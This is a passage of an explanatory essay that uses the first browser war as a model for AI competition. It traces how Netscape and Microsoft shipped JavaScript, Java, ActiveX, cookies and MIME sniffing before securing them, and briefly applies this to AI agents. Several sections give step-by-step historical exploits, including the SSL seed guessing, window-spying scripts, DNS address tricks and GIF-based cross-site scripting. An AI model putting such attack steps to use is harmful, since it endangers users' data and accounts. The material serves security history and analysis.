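# The first browser war as a model for AI competition: features shipped before they were secure

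## What was the first browser war, and what is it said to predict about AI?

The first browser war was the contest for users between Netscape Navigator and Microsoft's Internet Explorer from 1995 to 2001. Netscape had most of the market at the start, but by the end Microsoft had nearly all of it. Each company added features mainly to match or pass the other. Many security specialists think this race harmed users' privacy and the safety of their computers, in some cases for years after it ended. Companies that build AI systems also release new abilities quickly and in response to each other, which raises the question of whether the same thing is happening again.

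### What a browser does

A browser is a program that fetches pages from other people's computers and displays them. Scientists at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, wrote the first browsers so they could publish their papers, and the pages held text and links to more text. Mosaic, from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, added text boxes, buttons and menus, so that pages could collect information as well as show it. *The Buggy Browser*, a chapter of O'Reilly's handbook *Web Security and Commerce*, gives this history and opens with a warning that every new feature brings more chances for something to go wrong.

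Browser makers made the change that mattered most for security when they let web pages include active content, which is code that the browser runs. Examples are JavaScript, Java applets and Microsoft's ActiveX controls. From then on, people ran strangers' code just by visiting a page.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner or user did not allow. A program's attack surface is all the parts of it that an outsider can send input to. A browser that runs code, stores data and plays video has a larger attack surface than one that only displays text. Each capability that browser makers added widened the attack surface, according to *Web Security*, a set of teaching notes from Rutgers University. Differences between browsers added to the danger, because a feature that was safe in one could be open to attack in another.

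Browser makers did build some defences early. Netscape put a version of the same-origin policy into Navigator 2.0, the release that introduced JavaScript. The policy is a set of browser rules that try to stop a page from one site reading another site's data. For example, an unknown site should not be able to read a bank's site that is open in another window.

### Netscape against Microsoft

In 1994, Jim Clark, the founder of the computer maker Silicon Graphics, and Marc Andreessen, who had helped write the Mosaic browser, started the company that became Netscape. They hired several of Mosaic's other programmers and put their own browser online on October 13. Within weeks it had displaced Mosaic as the leading browser, according to The Digital Antiquarian's *A Web Around the World, Part 11* (2022). Most users owed $39 after a 90-day trial, but nothing in the program made them pay. Andreessen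 wanted users first and believed that "market share now equals revenue later."

In May 1995 Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, sent his executives a memo titled "The Internet Tidal Wave". The 1995 Blog's *25 years on, Bill Gates' Internet Tidal Wave memo* (2020) reprints the central passages. Gates described a feedback loop in which users attract content and content attracts users. He put Netscape's usage share at 70% and wrote that this let Netscape "determine which network extensions will catch on." A company with most of the users could add a feature of its own and expect website builders to adopt it. Gates concluded that "we have to match and beat their offerings" (also quoted in The 1995 Blog, 2015).

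Microsoft had another reason to worry about Navigator, which many people got for free. Programmers could write applications that ran inside Navigator on any kind of computer, and if enough of them did, people would need Windows less. Justice Department lawyers later argued that Microsoft set out to defeat this threat.

Microsoft licensed Mosaic code and released Internet Explorer 1 in August 1995. It loaded pages much more slowly than Netscape's browser and failed on many sites, because developers had tested their pages mainly with Netscape. Version 2, which the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's calls a hasty revision, followed three months later. Meanwhile, Netscape added Java applets and JavaScript in its own version 2. The programmer Brendan Eich wrote the first version of JavaScript in ten days. Jay Hoffmann writes in *Browser Wars* that Microsoft's browser team grew from six people at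 the start to about a hundred by version 3.

Netscape and Microsoft both released version 3 of their browsers in August 1996, and according to Dr. Dobb's, Microsoft had caught up on technology by then. The judge in the later antitrust case likewise found that by late 1996 the average user could see no significant difference in quality or features between the latest versions (Jackson, 1999, *How Did Microsoft Get Ahead of the Competition*, a reprint of part of the court's findings).

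A browser that only matched Netscape's was a problem for Microsoft, because it gave users no reason to switch. In December 1996 the Microsoft executive James Allchin wrote to his boss that he did not understand how Explorer was going to win, and concluded that the company had to "leverage Windows more". Internet Explorer 4, released in September 1997, was much more tightly integrated into Windows, and Windows 98 came with it installed. Netscape responded in January 1998 by making its browser free and announcing that it would publish the source code, which became the basis of the Mozilla project. That November the internet provider AOL agreed to buy Netscape for $4.2 billion. Netscape's programmers then began a long rewrite, never shipped a version 5, and released version 6 only in 2000. Microsoft released Internet Explorer 5 in 1999 and version 6 in 2001.

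Browser share figures from the period are rough because nobody counted users in one consistent way, but they leave no doubt that Explorer overtook Netscape. For 1995, Gates gave Netscape 70%, while *The Engines of Our Ingenuity*, a University of Houston radio series, gives it "well over ninety percent". In September 1997, Netscape's staff were still claiming 72% to Microsoft's 18%, on a sign they put on their lawn. For 2001, the radio series gives Explorer well over 90%, while *Learn It, Know It, Use It* (2001), an article in the trade magazine Engineered Systems, gives it close to 80% in March. *Internet Explorer 7.0* (2003), a post on the programmer's blog Joel on Software, estimated that more than 90% of the world was using Explorer 5 or 6 by June 2003.

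| Date | Usage share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 1995 | Netscape 70% | Gates, in The 1995 Blog |
| August 1996 | Explorer 18% | Dr. Dobb's |
| May 1998 | Explorer just over 50% | Hoffmann |
| 2000 | Explorer 80% | Hoffmann |
| March 2001 | Explorer close to 80%, Netscape about 20% | Engineered Systems |
| June 2003 | Explorer more than 90% | Joel on Software |

### The case that users paid for the features

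The *Cure53 Browser Security White Paper* (Heiderich, Inführ and colleagues, 2017), a survey by the Berlin security-testing firm Cure53, gives the usual verdict on these years, which is that the browser wars made features flourish while "taking a toll on privacy and security." According to the paper, the market moved so fast that people in it often underestimated or disregarded the cost of attacks, and attackers could exploit early browsers with trivial tricks. Browser makers did compete on security, in its account, but business considerations usually took priority.

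This is one paragraph of background in a 330-page document about how well Google's Chrome and Microsoft's Edge and Internet Explorer 11 stood up to attack in 2017. Heiderich and colleagues offer no evidence for it. Google also paid for the paper. Two of its employees were closely involved in choosing what to test and reviewed the text as it developed. The researchers had wanted to include Firefox and Safari but settled on three browsers after meetings with Google. They insist that the money did not affect their results. The funding probably matters more for the product comparison than for a remark about the 1990s, though Google, as the maker of a newer browser, does benefit from a history that makes the old ones look bad. The remark is best read as a summary of what many specialists believe, and proof has to come from documents of the time.

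Michal Zalewski's book *The Tangled Web* (2011) contains a more detailed complaint, part of which appeared as iTnews' *The evolution of a threat*. A personal computer keeps documents, applications and the operating system apart, so opening a text file is unlikely to expose anyone's email. A browser mixes documents and code in the same page and only partly separates one site from another. Zalewski found no shared security model underneath, and he describes the whole as "hundreds of small, clever hacks". The same-origin policy comes closest to such a model, but it exists in at least seven varieties, which draw the boundary between sites in slightly different places, and it governs only a small share of the ways sites interact. Several dozen unrelated mechanisms govern the rest.

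Zalewski's charge differs slightly from Cure53's. He does not blame competition in this passage, and defences can grow piecemeal without any rival. He also calls it unfair to blame browser makers alone for leaving dangerous decisions to untrained users, because the whole computing industry had no good answer to that problem. Heiderich and colleagues themselves recall that some people in information security still mocked browser security around 2002. So there are at least two explanations for the insecure browsers of the 1990s. The companies may have been in too much of a hurry to protect their users, or they may not have known how. The comparison with AI depends on hurry having been at least partly responsible.

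### What people take from it for AI

Writers who compare AI to the browser war have often focused on business. Fortune's *By invoking the legendary 1995 tidal wave memo Microsoft boss Satya Nadella* (2023) likened the competition among Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to the fight between Gates and Netscape. Axios' *AI race's winner might not yet be born* (2025) compares OpenAI to Netscape, as the startup that opened the market, and concludes that nobody should feel sure who will dominate it. Google did not exist in 1996, released Chrome only in 2008, and now has the most popular browser.

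Others have drawn a lesson about market power. Miikkulainen, Greenstein and colleagues (2019) argue in *Better Future through AI* that Microsoft cut off competition by bundling its browser with Windows, and that innovation then stopped for several years, until the antitrust case and mobile computing revived it. They conclude that no company should be able to use its dominance of another part of the industry to force its AI on people, and they recommend open competition and common standards. That recommendation is in tension with the safety version of the analogy, in which competition causes the problem.

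The safety version applies most directly to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions for a user, such as browsing, sending email or buying. An agent that reads its user's email takes input from anyone who has the address, so it has a very large attack surface, much like a browser that runs code from whatever page the user opens. The prediction that AI developers will repeat the browser makers' mistakes rests on five claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

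1. Rivals compete on what buyers can see, and buyers cannot see security. Anyone can tell within minutes whether a browser is fast or whether an agent can book a flight, but a vulnerability may stay hidden until somebody uses it. When the reviewer Walt Mossberg preferred Internet Explorer 3 to Navigator 3 in 1996, the reasons were ease of use and a cleaner interface, Hoffmann reports. Visible signs of safety do not help much either: Zalewski cites a 2006 study by Berkeley and Harvard researchers in which casual users were almost universally oblivious to signals such as the lock icon. There is some evidence on the other side. Microsoft added features to Internet Explorer 2 partly to ease consumers' worries about security, according to Dr. Dobb's, so companies will sell security when enough customers ask for it.

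2. Features therefore ship before their defences. Most of the weight here is on "therefore". Any new technology has flaws that nobody foresaw, and a company that ships one of those has not necessarily cut a corner. The claim is that developers knew of the danger, or could have found it with a little more time, and released the feature anyway because a rival was close behind. An AI company fits the pattern if it releases an agent while aware that it cannot reliably stop outsiders from steering it.

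3. Early designs become hard to remove. Once people have built websites on a feature, a browser maker who withdraws it breaks those sites, and annoyed users may go elsewhere. A choice that someone made in a hurry can then bind engineers for decades. The equivalent in AI would be businesses that have arranged their work around an agent with broad access to their files and accounts. It is less obvious that the models themselves will prove so durable, since developers keep replacing them.

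4. A winner who has locked users in stops investing in safety. Lock-in is a state in which changing supplier costs users or developers more than they would gain. By mid-2003 there had been "virtually no work" on Internet Explorer for a couple of years, according to Joel on Software, because Microsoft felt that it had already won. This claim pulls against the idea that rivalry causes the neglect. Both could be right, with rivalry producing the insecure features and monopoly leaving them unrepaired, but then it is unclear whether a government worried about AI safety should want more competition or less.

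5. Repair comes late, after public harm or new competition. Mozilla released Firefox 1.0 in November 2004, three years after Internet Explorer 6, and Chrome arrived four years after that. How far this should worry anyone about AI depends on how much damage a flawed system can do in the meantime, and on whether a regulator, a court or a large customer can force the repair sooner than a new rival would.

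## Which browser features weakened security and privacy, and how?

Security researchers found holes in most of the new browser features within a year or two of their release, and published how the attacks worked. Some of the holes were mistakes, which Netscape and Microsoft started fixing once they knew. The companies understood other holes but kept them, because removing them would have cost money or given up an advantage. The two kinds need different remedies, though people who draw the comparison with AI tend to blame haste for both. Another six months of testing might have caught a programming mistake, but it would not have led either company to turn off third-party cookies, which both left on through years of public argument. The features below are ordered roughly from plain mistakes to deliberate choices.

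### Netscape's guessable keys

Netscape wanted people to shop online without strangers on the network reading their credit card numbers, so it created the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), which encrypted traffic between a browser and a website. Somebody broke the first version within ten minutes of its unveiling, according to Peter Gutmann's *A history of Netscape/MSIE problems* (1996), a draft he posted to a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts.

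A more serious failure involved random numbers. The browser picked a secret key for each secure connection, and an eavesdropper needed that key to read the traffic. There are far too many possible 128-bit keys to try them all. But computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and anyone who runs the same formula from the same seed gets the same key. An attacker could therefore guess the seed instead of the key.

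In September 1995 Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, graduate students at Berkeley, worked out how Netscape chose its seed on Unix computers. The browser combined the time of day, down to the microsecond, with two process numbers, which Unix assigns to running programs. One was the browser's own and the other belonged to the program that had launched it. An eavesdropper could tell from the traffic when the connection began, to the second. Anybody with an account on the same computer could look up the process numbers with a standard command. An attacker with both pieces of information had only the microseconds left to guess, which have a million possible values.

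An attacker without an account also had to guess the process numbers, which typically ran up to about 32,768 (2^15). The launching program's number was often 1, which left only one number to guess. The attacker then needed at most 32,768 times a million guesses, or about 33 billion.

| What the eavesdropper has to guess | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| A 128-bit key, with no clues | 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38 |
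| A 40-bit key, with no clues | 2^40, about 1.1 trillion |
| The microsecond and one process number | about 33 billion |
| The microsecond alone | 1 million |

A key meant to have 128 bits of strength had only about 20, or about a million possibilities, which a workstation of the time could try in about a minute.

Netscape soon issued a version with a better seed. The weak seed looks like an ordinary mistake, because Netscape had gained nothing from it and users lost nothing when it was fixed. Hurry may have contributed, but programmers also make mistakes like this when they aren't rushed. The 40-bit keys in the table were a result of US export rules, which kept strong encryption out of the version Netscape sold abroad. In 1995, people outside the company showed that they could find a 40-bit key by trying every possible one.

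### JavaScript

JavaScript let a page react to its user without fetching a new page from the website. For example, a form could check that the user had filled in every box, or a link could lead to different pages depending on the time of day.

The ten days Brendan Eich spent writing the first version of JavaScript are a popular but slightly misleading example of haste. Wirfs-Brock and Eich (2020), in *JavaScript*, explain that those days in May 1995 produced a prototype, which Eich needed to convince doubters at Netscape and Sun Microsystems that Netscape could make such a language at all. Eich recalls on a personal blog that connecting it to the browser took the rest of the year. Most of the security holes concerned what a script could reach inside the browser, so they date from those later months.

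The August 1995 deadline, when Netscape stopped adding features to Navigator 2.0, probably mattered more. JavaScript was a minor part of that release and had to fit its schedule, so Netscape shipped whatever was working or nearly working by then. The company had turned down a low takeover offer from Microsoft in late 1994 and expected Microsoft to attack it directly. It also decided against existing languages such as Perl and Python partly to get to market sooner. Shortly before the release, Eich told an interviewer that JavaScript had been "too much of a one-man show" and that users would find plenty of small bugs.

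In March 1996 a newsletter from IEEE, the engineers' association, listed three serious bugs. A script could disguise the upload button to trick users into sending a file from their disk to a stranger. It could also list the contents of the disk, and it could record the address of every page the user visited in a session and pass the list on.

*JavaScript: The Definitive Guide* describes an attack that stole a user's browsing history. Navigator kept copies of recently viewed pages and could display a list of them. A script opened that list in a window too small to notice, copied the links into hidden fields of a form and submitted the form to the attacker's website.

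Netscape had to replace Navigator 2.0 four weeks after releasing it, according to a San Jose Mercury News report that Ingram forwarded to a security mailing list (*JavaScript bugs exposed*, 1996). Version 2.01 let users turn JavaScript off but still had some of 2.0's security holes.

Worse followed in 1997, when Vinod Anupam and Alain Mayer of Bell Labs found a way to watch nearly everything a person did in a browser. They describe the attack in Anupam and Mayer (1998), *Security of Web Browser Scripting Languages*:

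1. The user opens a page on a hostile site. A script on the page opens a second window, which the attacker can make small or hide behind the first.
2. Both windows hold pages from the same site, so the browser lets scripts in one read the other. Websites had good uses for this, such as an application spread over several windows.
3. The user moves on to a shop or a bank in the first window. The browser should now cut the connection between the windows, but it does not.
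4. The script in the second window copies what the user types, including passwords and card numbers, and sends it to the attacker.

Encryption did not prevent the attack, because the script read the data inside the browser, before encryption or after decryption. A company firewall did not prevent it either. Anupam and Mayer point out that the attack did not take over the whole computer. The CERT Coordination Center (1997), which publishes security warnings, listed versions 2, 3 and 4 of Navigator and versions 3 and 4 of Explorer as vulnerable, and both companies worked on patches.

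Anupam and Mayer blamed the trouble on the fact that nobody had written down at the start what scripts were allowed to do. Engineers patched one hole at a time, and attackers broke some of the patches. Anupam and Mayer thought that a proper set of rules from the beginning would very likely have prevented most of the holes. They were promoting their own set of rules, Secure JS, so they had some stake in that conclusion.

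Attackers got round Navigator's same-origin policy by planting code in the form of a web address, which the browser ran without applying the policy. Explorer 3 copied JavaScript but had no such policy, even though the early JavaScript holes had been public for months when Microsoft released it. Of all the episodes in this period, the release of Explorer 3 best fits the charge that companies shipped features before building defences for them in order to catch up with a rival.

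### Java applets

Java applets were larger programs, for things like chat rooms and animations. Sun, which created Java, took the danger of running strangers' code seriously from the start. It designed applets to run in the browser without access to anything valuable. In Navigator, an applet could not read or write the user's files, and it could open network connections only to the computer it had come from. The network restriction should have kept a hostile site's applet from exploring the internal network of the user's employer.

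Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996) showed in *Java Security* how to defeat the network rule. A browser looks up a site's name to find the numerical address of its computer. Whoever owns the name controls the lookup's result, which can include several addresses. Suppose the attacker's computer has address A, and an internal computer at the victim's employer has address V.

1. The browser looks up the site that the applet came from and gets A.
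2. The applet asks to connect to another name that the attacker owns. The attacker has arranged for this lookup to return both V and A.
3. The browser compares the two lists, finds A in both, and allows the connection.
4. The applet connects to V.

The browser based a security decision on information the attacker supplied. To show that this mattered, Dean and colleagues wrote an applet that exploited an old flaw in a mail program to run commands on the other machine. Sun and Netscape patched the lookup flaw, but the researchers had a second attack that reopened it.

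Netscape had some warning about Java before Navigator 2.0 was final. Wallach and Dean (1995) described several attacks on Sun's own browser that November in *Security Flaws in the HotJava Web Browser*. Netscape's version closed some of HotJava's holes, but in 1996 the CERT staff still recommended turning Java off in Navigator until patches arrived, as IEEE's newsletter reported. Balfanz, Felten and colleagues (1997) looked at Explorer as well in a follow-up also called *Java Security*, and again reported a significant number of flaws.

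Haste alone does not easily explain Java's security flaws. Sun had spent several years on Java and had designed it with hostile code in mind, which is roughly what Anupam and Mayer wished someone had done for JavaScript. Dean and colleagues traced the flaws partly to coding errors and unintended interactions between features, but also to weaknesses in the design process. Careful design seems to have limited the damage without coming close to preventing it. Sun also treated attacks that merely froze the browser as a low priority.

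### ActiveX

ActiveX was Microsoft's response to Java, and the trade press described it that way at the time (WatersTechnology, *Microsoft Web Tech Conference Has Financial Attendees*). An ActiveX control was in effect an ordinary Windows program that a web page could install and run. It could do almost anything that other programs on the computer could do, which made it attractive to developers but dangerous for users.

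Microsoft relied on signatures instead of confining these programs. Under Authenticode, publishers signed their controls. The signature let the browser show who had published a program and check that nobody had altered it since it was signed, but it was not evidence that the program was safe.

In June 1996, a programmer named Fred McLain demonstrated the danger with a control called Exploder, which shut down Windows 95 and, on computers that supported it, switched off the power. In August he signed it with a certificate from VeriSign, a company that issued such certificates to publishers. Exploder was then correctly signed, but it still shut down users' computers. Microsoft's *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) treats the matter as one of accountability. On that view, the signature had done its job because it identified who was responsible.

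The Chaos Computer Club, a group of hackers from Hamburg, gave a more alarming demonstration on German television in January 1997. *Electronic Funds Transfer without stealing PIN/TAN* (Weber-Wulff, 1997) summarised a newspaper's account of it. The victim only had to visit a web page, which installed an ActiveX control that searched the computer for Quicken, a popular program for managing personal finances and paying bills. If the control found Quicken, it added a payment to the orders waiting to go to the bank. Quicken sent the forged order the next time the user logged on to the bank (Wingfield, 1997, *ActiveX used as hacking tool*). The thief never needed the user's identification number or the separate transaction number that protected German bank transfers.

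Microsoft responded with a "Security Advisor" page on its website and a warning to be careful about downloads, according to American Banker's *Internet Banking Hits Another Security Snag*. The club's magazine, Die Datenschleuder (1997), advised readers not to trust any internet applet and ran an article whose title described ActiveX as the insecurity of a software philosophy.

This can fairly be called a matter of philosophy, because ActiveX worked as Microsoft had designed it, and no patch could have made it safe without removing the access that made it useful. Microsoft's reliance on signatures had some basis, since people who buy software in a shop also rely on the publisher's name, and Java's confinement had turned out to have flaws. But most people install a new program from a shop a few times a year, while a browser user could meet a new control on any page. A signature could also help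 the police to find whoever published a harmful control, but it could not stop the control from doing damage. Rivalry with Java helps to explain why Microsoft wanted something like ActiveX, and perhaps why it wanted it soon. But Microsoft did without confinement because of what the product was for, and it isn't clear that more time would have changed that decision.

### A browser built into Windows

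After Microsoft built Explorer into Windows, a browser crash was more likely to bring down the whole system, and a virus that came in through Explorer could more easily infect other parts of it. The judge in the antitrust case found that Microsoft had "unjustifiably jeopardized the stability and security of the operating system" (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Findings of Fact*, paragraph 174).

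The finding applies only to the extent that Microsoft mixed browser code with Windows code more than any consumer benefit required. The judge accepted that many, if not most, people gained from getting a browser with Windows at no extra charge. The dispute was over whether Microsoft had to make the browser so hard to remove.

Edward Felten, one of the Princeton researchers who had found the holes in Java, wrote a program that removed web browsing from Windows 98. The judge found that a revised version did not harm Windows' speed or stability and reduced its memory use by about a fifth. Microsoft objected that the program only hid the browser, since nearly all the code stayed on the disk. The judge replied that code provides no function unless the computer runs it. James Allchin of Microsoft had tried to show at trial that the program damaged Windows, but he used a computer with other software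 installed, and the judge drew no conclusion from the demonstration.

Paragraph 174 comes from a ruling about monopoly and doesn't count crashes or infections, so it is good evidence that the design added risk but weak evidence of how much harm followed. The judge was much firmer about the reason for the design. Explorer 1 and 2 had been separate programs that users could easily remove, and the judge found no technical reason for refusing to supply Windows without a browser. Allchin described the choice as one about "distribution". Microsoft had enough time, but it accepted a less secure design because that design helped it win.

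### Cookies

Cookies let a website link one request from a browser to the next. Without such a mechanism, the site handles each request as though it were the browser's first, so a shop cannot keep track of what is in a shopper's basket. A cookie is a short piece of text that a site gives the browser to store, and the browser sends it back with every later request to that site. Lou Montulli of Netscape wrote the specification after a Netscape customer asked for a feature like this, and the company included cookies in its first public browser in autumn 1994.

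Shah and Kesan (2001), in *The Role of Institutions in the Design of Communication Technologies*, report that Netscape was under extreme pressure to release a browser quickly and believed its survival depended on being first. They conclude that Netscape wanted market share and was not trying to minimise the loss of privacy. Microsoft had no browser yet, so Netscape was racing to replace Mosaic.

Netscape intended browsers to return a cookie only to the site that had set it. ESPN, for example, could not read a cookie from the New York Times. But web pages often include content from other sites. When a page included an image stored on an advertiser's server, the browser fetched the image from that server, and Netscape's specification let the advertiser send a cookie with it. This is called a third-party cookie because it comes from a site other than the one the user is visiting.

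Shah and Kesan give the example of DoubleClick, a company that placed advertisements on both ESPN's site and the New York Times's. The pages and the number below are invented, but the steps are how the system worked:

1. A user opens a page about tennis on ESPN's site. The page includes a DoubleClick advertisement, so the browser asks DoubleClick for the image. The request normally includes the address of the ESPN page.
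2. DoubleClick sends the image and a cookie containing the number 4471. It records that 4471 was reading about tennis.
3. The next day the same user opens an article about mortgages in the New York Times, which also carries a DoubleClick advertisement. The browser requests the image, and this time it sends the number 4471 along with the address of the article.
4. DoubleClick now has two entries under 4471 and knows that one browser made both visits.

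With thousands of sites in the network, the entries form a detailed record of what one person reads. DoubleClick does not yet know who 4471 is, but if that person buys something from one of the sites and the seller passes on the name, DoubleClick can attach it to the entire history. None of this involves a vulnerability in the usual sense, since ESPN and the New York Times never see each other's cookies and the browser follows its rules throughout.

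The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body that sets technical standards for the internet, noticed the danger early. In December 1995 it formed a small group to write a standard for cookies, led by David Kristol of Bell Labs and including Montulli. By February 1996 Koen Holtman, a Dutch member, had realized that third-party cookies could in theory be used to profile people, and he persuaded the others that Europeans at least would object. A European directive of October 1995 already called for people's informed consent before anyone collected such data. At the time, the group was barely aware that advertising networks existed, and DoubleClick was about a month old.

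The result was RFC 2109, published in February 1997. It allowed browsers to offer an option to accept third-party cookies, but the option had to be off by default. The reasoning was that people who visit ESPN's site can expect to deal with ESPN, but they can't tell in advance that their browser will also contact DoubleClick, so they have no chance to refuse. The steering group that oversaw Kristol's group would have preferred even stricter wording.

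Both sides understood that the default setting would determine whether most users' browsers accepted third-party cookies. Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick protested in March 1997 that turning these cookies off by default would be much the same as banning them, because "99% of the population will see no reason to change the default". He was probably right. The measurement company WebSideStory later examined more than a billion page views and found that users had rejected fewer than 1% of cookies.

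Critics of the rule had some reasonable arguments. Yaron Goland of Microsoft warned that small websites depended on advertising and might close. Others pointed out that companies could share information about users in less visible ways, so the rule might give people a false sense of security. Supporters replied that DoubleClick could still show advertisements without third-party cookies and would lose only the ability to choose them by following people from site to site. Dan Jaye, a participant from the advertising side, proposed a compromise in which outside auditors would certify how a company used its cookies and each user would decide which uses to accept. By August 1997 the participants were repeating the same arguments.

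Netscape and Microsoft both left third-party cookies on by default, although Netscape added a setting for refusing them. Kristol thought they did this because they gave browsers away and made their money selling server software to websites. The websites wanted advertising revenue, and the advertising networks that supplied it wanted to target their advertisements.

RFC 2109 also had a technical fault, which gave the companies a better reason not to adopt it whole. The standard added new labels to cookies, and the two browsers handled unfamiliar labels differently. Navigator treated the first item it received as the cookie, while Explorer used the last unfamiliar item and so sent back the wrong one. Kristol's group did not get a corrected standard published until October 2000, and the major companies largely ignored it too. By then websites had built their shops around Netscape's original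 cookies and had little reason to change. But a browser maker could have switched off third-party cookies without using the new labels, so the fault does not explain why browsers accepted those cookies by default.

Cookies therefore involved both kinds of failure. Shah and Kesan call the third-party cookie a loophole, and Netscape may well have left it open in 1994 because it was rushing. After February 1997, haste was no longer an excuse, because the companies had a published explanation of the danger and could remedy it by changing one setting.

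When journalists asked Kristol in 1997 for an example of real cookie abuse, he had none to give. In January 2000, it emerged that DoubleClick, which was merging with the marketing company Abacus Direct, had compiled profiles of 100,000 people without their knowledge and intended to sell the profiles. A federal investigation followed. Shah and Kesan found that in 2001 the latest versions of both browsers still accepted third-party cookies by default.

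European lawmakers eventually required companies to get consent before using tracking cookies. This has had limited effect because, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014) observes in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, many people click "I agree" on whatever a website shows them. Changing the default works better, and some browser makers have done it. Mozilla's Firefox began blocking cookies from known trackers by default in 2019, and Apple's Safari has blocked all third-party cookies since 2020. Neither company depends on tracking people across websites for its income.

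Google, which bought DoubleClick in 2008 and earns most of its money from advertising, promised in January 2020 to remove third-party cookies from Chrome within two years. It postponed the date several times while it tried to develop replacements for advertisers. Google's self-interest was one obstacle, and Britain's competition authority was another. The regulator feared that the change would hurt rival advertising companies and strengthen Google, which has plenty of other information about its users. In July 2024 Google gave up the plan and said it would ask users to choose instead. In April 2025 it dropped the proposed prompt too. Chrome users who wanted to block third-party cookies still had to find the setting themselves, although RFC 2109 had called for blocking them by default 28 years earlier.

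## Why did browsers fill with undocumented workarounds, and why did these last?

Third-party cookies lasted because companies made money from them. Browser makers also kept many unsafe behaviours that made nobody money, because existing websites depended on them.

Websites came to depend on undocumented browser behaviour through ordinary testing. Developers checked their pages in the most popular browser and stopped when they looked right, so they never found the mistakes that browser tolerated. Those pages might then fail in another browser, so the rival's programmers copied the tolerance. They had no written rules to follow and had to work out the behaviour by experiment. Their copy was never quite exact, and some websites came to depend on the differences as well.

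According to Google's *Browser Security Handbook, part 2* (Zalewski, 2008), the more tricks a browser had for coping with badly configured websites, the better it looked next to its rivals. Users did not care whose fault a broken page was, so a page that opened in Explorer but not in Navigator gave Explorer an advantage. Website owners had little reason to correct errors that their visitors never saw.

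### Why Explorer called itself Mozilla

A browser identifies itself to websites by sending a short text, called the user-agent string, with each request. Netscape's browser gave its name as "Mozilla", short for "Mosaic Killer", according to WebAIM's *History of the browser user-agent string*. Netscape supported frames, which split a window into separate panes, but the Mosaic browser did not. Many website builders therefore made two versions of their pages. Niels Leenheer's *A brief history of the User-Agent string* says they sent the better one to any browser whose string began with "Mozilla".

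This was a problem for Microsoft. Explorer 3 could display frames, as a history on wiumlie.no notes, but websites that looked only for "Mozilla" would have sent it the plain pages. Microsoft therefore "made their browser lie", in the words of Zawinski (1998), in *user-agent strings*, a proposal for the Mozilla project. One version of Explorer 3 identified itself like this:

`Mozilla/2.0 (compatible; MSIE 3.02; Update a; AOL 3.0; Windows 95)`

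The real name, MSIE, appears only inside the brackets, where a website that checked the first word would not look.

Zawinski wanted a tidier format for future browsers, but he did not want to break existing web servers and the programs that analysed their records. He therefore kept "Mozilla" at the front, with a version number no lower than 4. Browsers still send the name. The number after it is now usually 5, which would mean Netscape Navigator 5, a browser Netscape never released.

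The false name probably did little harm to security, but it shows why no company could drop such a workaround on its own. A browser that gave its real name would have received worse pages immediately, while the websites responsible would have lost almost nothing.

### Guessing what a file is

Guessing file types did more damage. When a website sends a file, it normally attaches a label such as "image/gif" for a picture or "text/html" for a web page. The earliest version of the web's protocol had no labels, and many servers later sent wrong ones, so browser makers programmed their browsers to guess the type from the file's contents.

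HTTP allowed a browser to guess what kind of file it had received only when the label giving its type was missing, but Internet Explorer guessed even when the label was there. According to the blog post *internet explorer facilitates cross site scripting* (2007), it treated nearly any file as a web page if it found HTML tags in the first few hundred bytes. The post demonstrates this with a working script hidden in the comment field of a picture.

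This matters because a web page can run scripts and a picture should not. Song, in *WebBlaze*, a 2010 talk about research at Berkeley, shows how an attacker could have used Wikipedia to run a script in other people's browsers. Wikipedia accepted a file as a GIF picture if it began with the four characters "GIF8". Explorer 7 looked for five characters, either "GIF87" or "GIF89", which are the two real versions of the format. Both tests work on genuine pictures, but an attacker could exploit the gap between them:

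1. The attacker uploads a file that begins with "GIF88" and continues with a script.
2. Wikipedia's filter finds "GIF8" and accepts the file as a picture.
3. Another user opens the file in Explorer 7. Wikipedia labels it as a GIF.
4. Explorer finds neither "GIF87" nor "GIF89". It does find a script tag, so it treats the file as a web page and runs the script.

The script came from Wikipedia's address, so the same-origin policy gives it the same access as Wikipedia's own scripts, and it can use the victim's account. This is a form of cross-site scripting, an attack in which a trusted site delivers an attacker's script to its users.

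HotCRP, a program that academic conferences use to manage submissions, had a similar gap. An author could upload a file that began like a genuine paper in the PostScript format but had a script in its second line. When a reviewer opened the paper in Explorer 7, the script could submit a glowing review of it.

Microsoft and Apple had not published their guessing rules, so Song's group extracted them from the compiled programs of Explorer 7 and Safari 3.1. The researchers then used a computer to search for files that common upload filters would accept but the browsers would treat as web pages. They found attacks using seven file types.

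Zalewski points out that browser makers adopted the guessing before websites commonly stored photographs and documents uploaded by the public. While a site's owner controlled every file on it, a wrong guess was mostly a nuisance. A few more months of testing in 1996 would probably not have revealed the danger, so it would be unfair to blame haste alone.

By the time the danger was clear, browsers could not remove the feature without breaking some websites. Song estimated that a browser that did not guess would break about 1% of the responses it received, enough for a user who visits a few hundred pages to notice. The slides summarized the commercial problem as "Works in IE + fails in Firefox = Firefox's problem".

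The researchers proposed that browsers keep guessing file types but never treat a harmless type as one that can run scripts. Google adopted this fully in Chrome, and Microsoft adopted it partly in Internet Explorer 8. Microsoft also let websites turn off some of the guessing by sending an instruction, "nosniff", but this protected only sites whose owners knew about it. In 2012, security testers still turned an uploaded .zip file into a cross-site scripting attack on a customer's website (Fox-IT, *mime sniffing feature or vulnerability*, 2012).

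Another remedy was to standardise the guessing. *Content-Type Processing Model* (Barth and Hickson, 2009), a draft internet standard, advised browser makers to avoid guessing whenever possible and, if they did guess, to follow exactly the same procedure so that websites could predict the result. A later version is still in force as *MIME Sniffing*, maintained by the web standards group WHATWG. It includes a workaround for an old bug in the Apache web server, a check for four exact labels that old copies of Apache wrongly attached to files they did not recognise.

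### Repairing broken pages

HTML uses tags to mark where a heading, a link or a script begins and ends. Authors often forget a closing tag or misplace one, and browsers repair the page instead of refusing to show it. This let people publish without learning the rules properly, which almost certainly helped the web spread. Similarly, Zalewski thinks the freedom to include material from other people's sites likely contributed to the web's success.

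The repairs cause trouble when a website shows text that its users have written. The site needs a filter that removes scripts from comments, and the filter has to read each comment exactly as the browser will. *Consideration Points Detecting Cross-Site Scripting* (2009) gives several examples of how this can fail:

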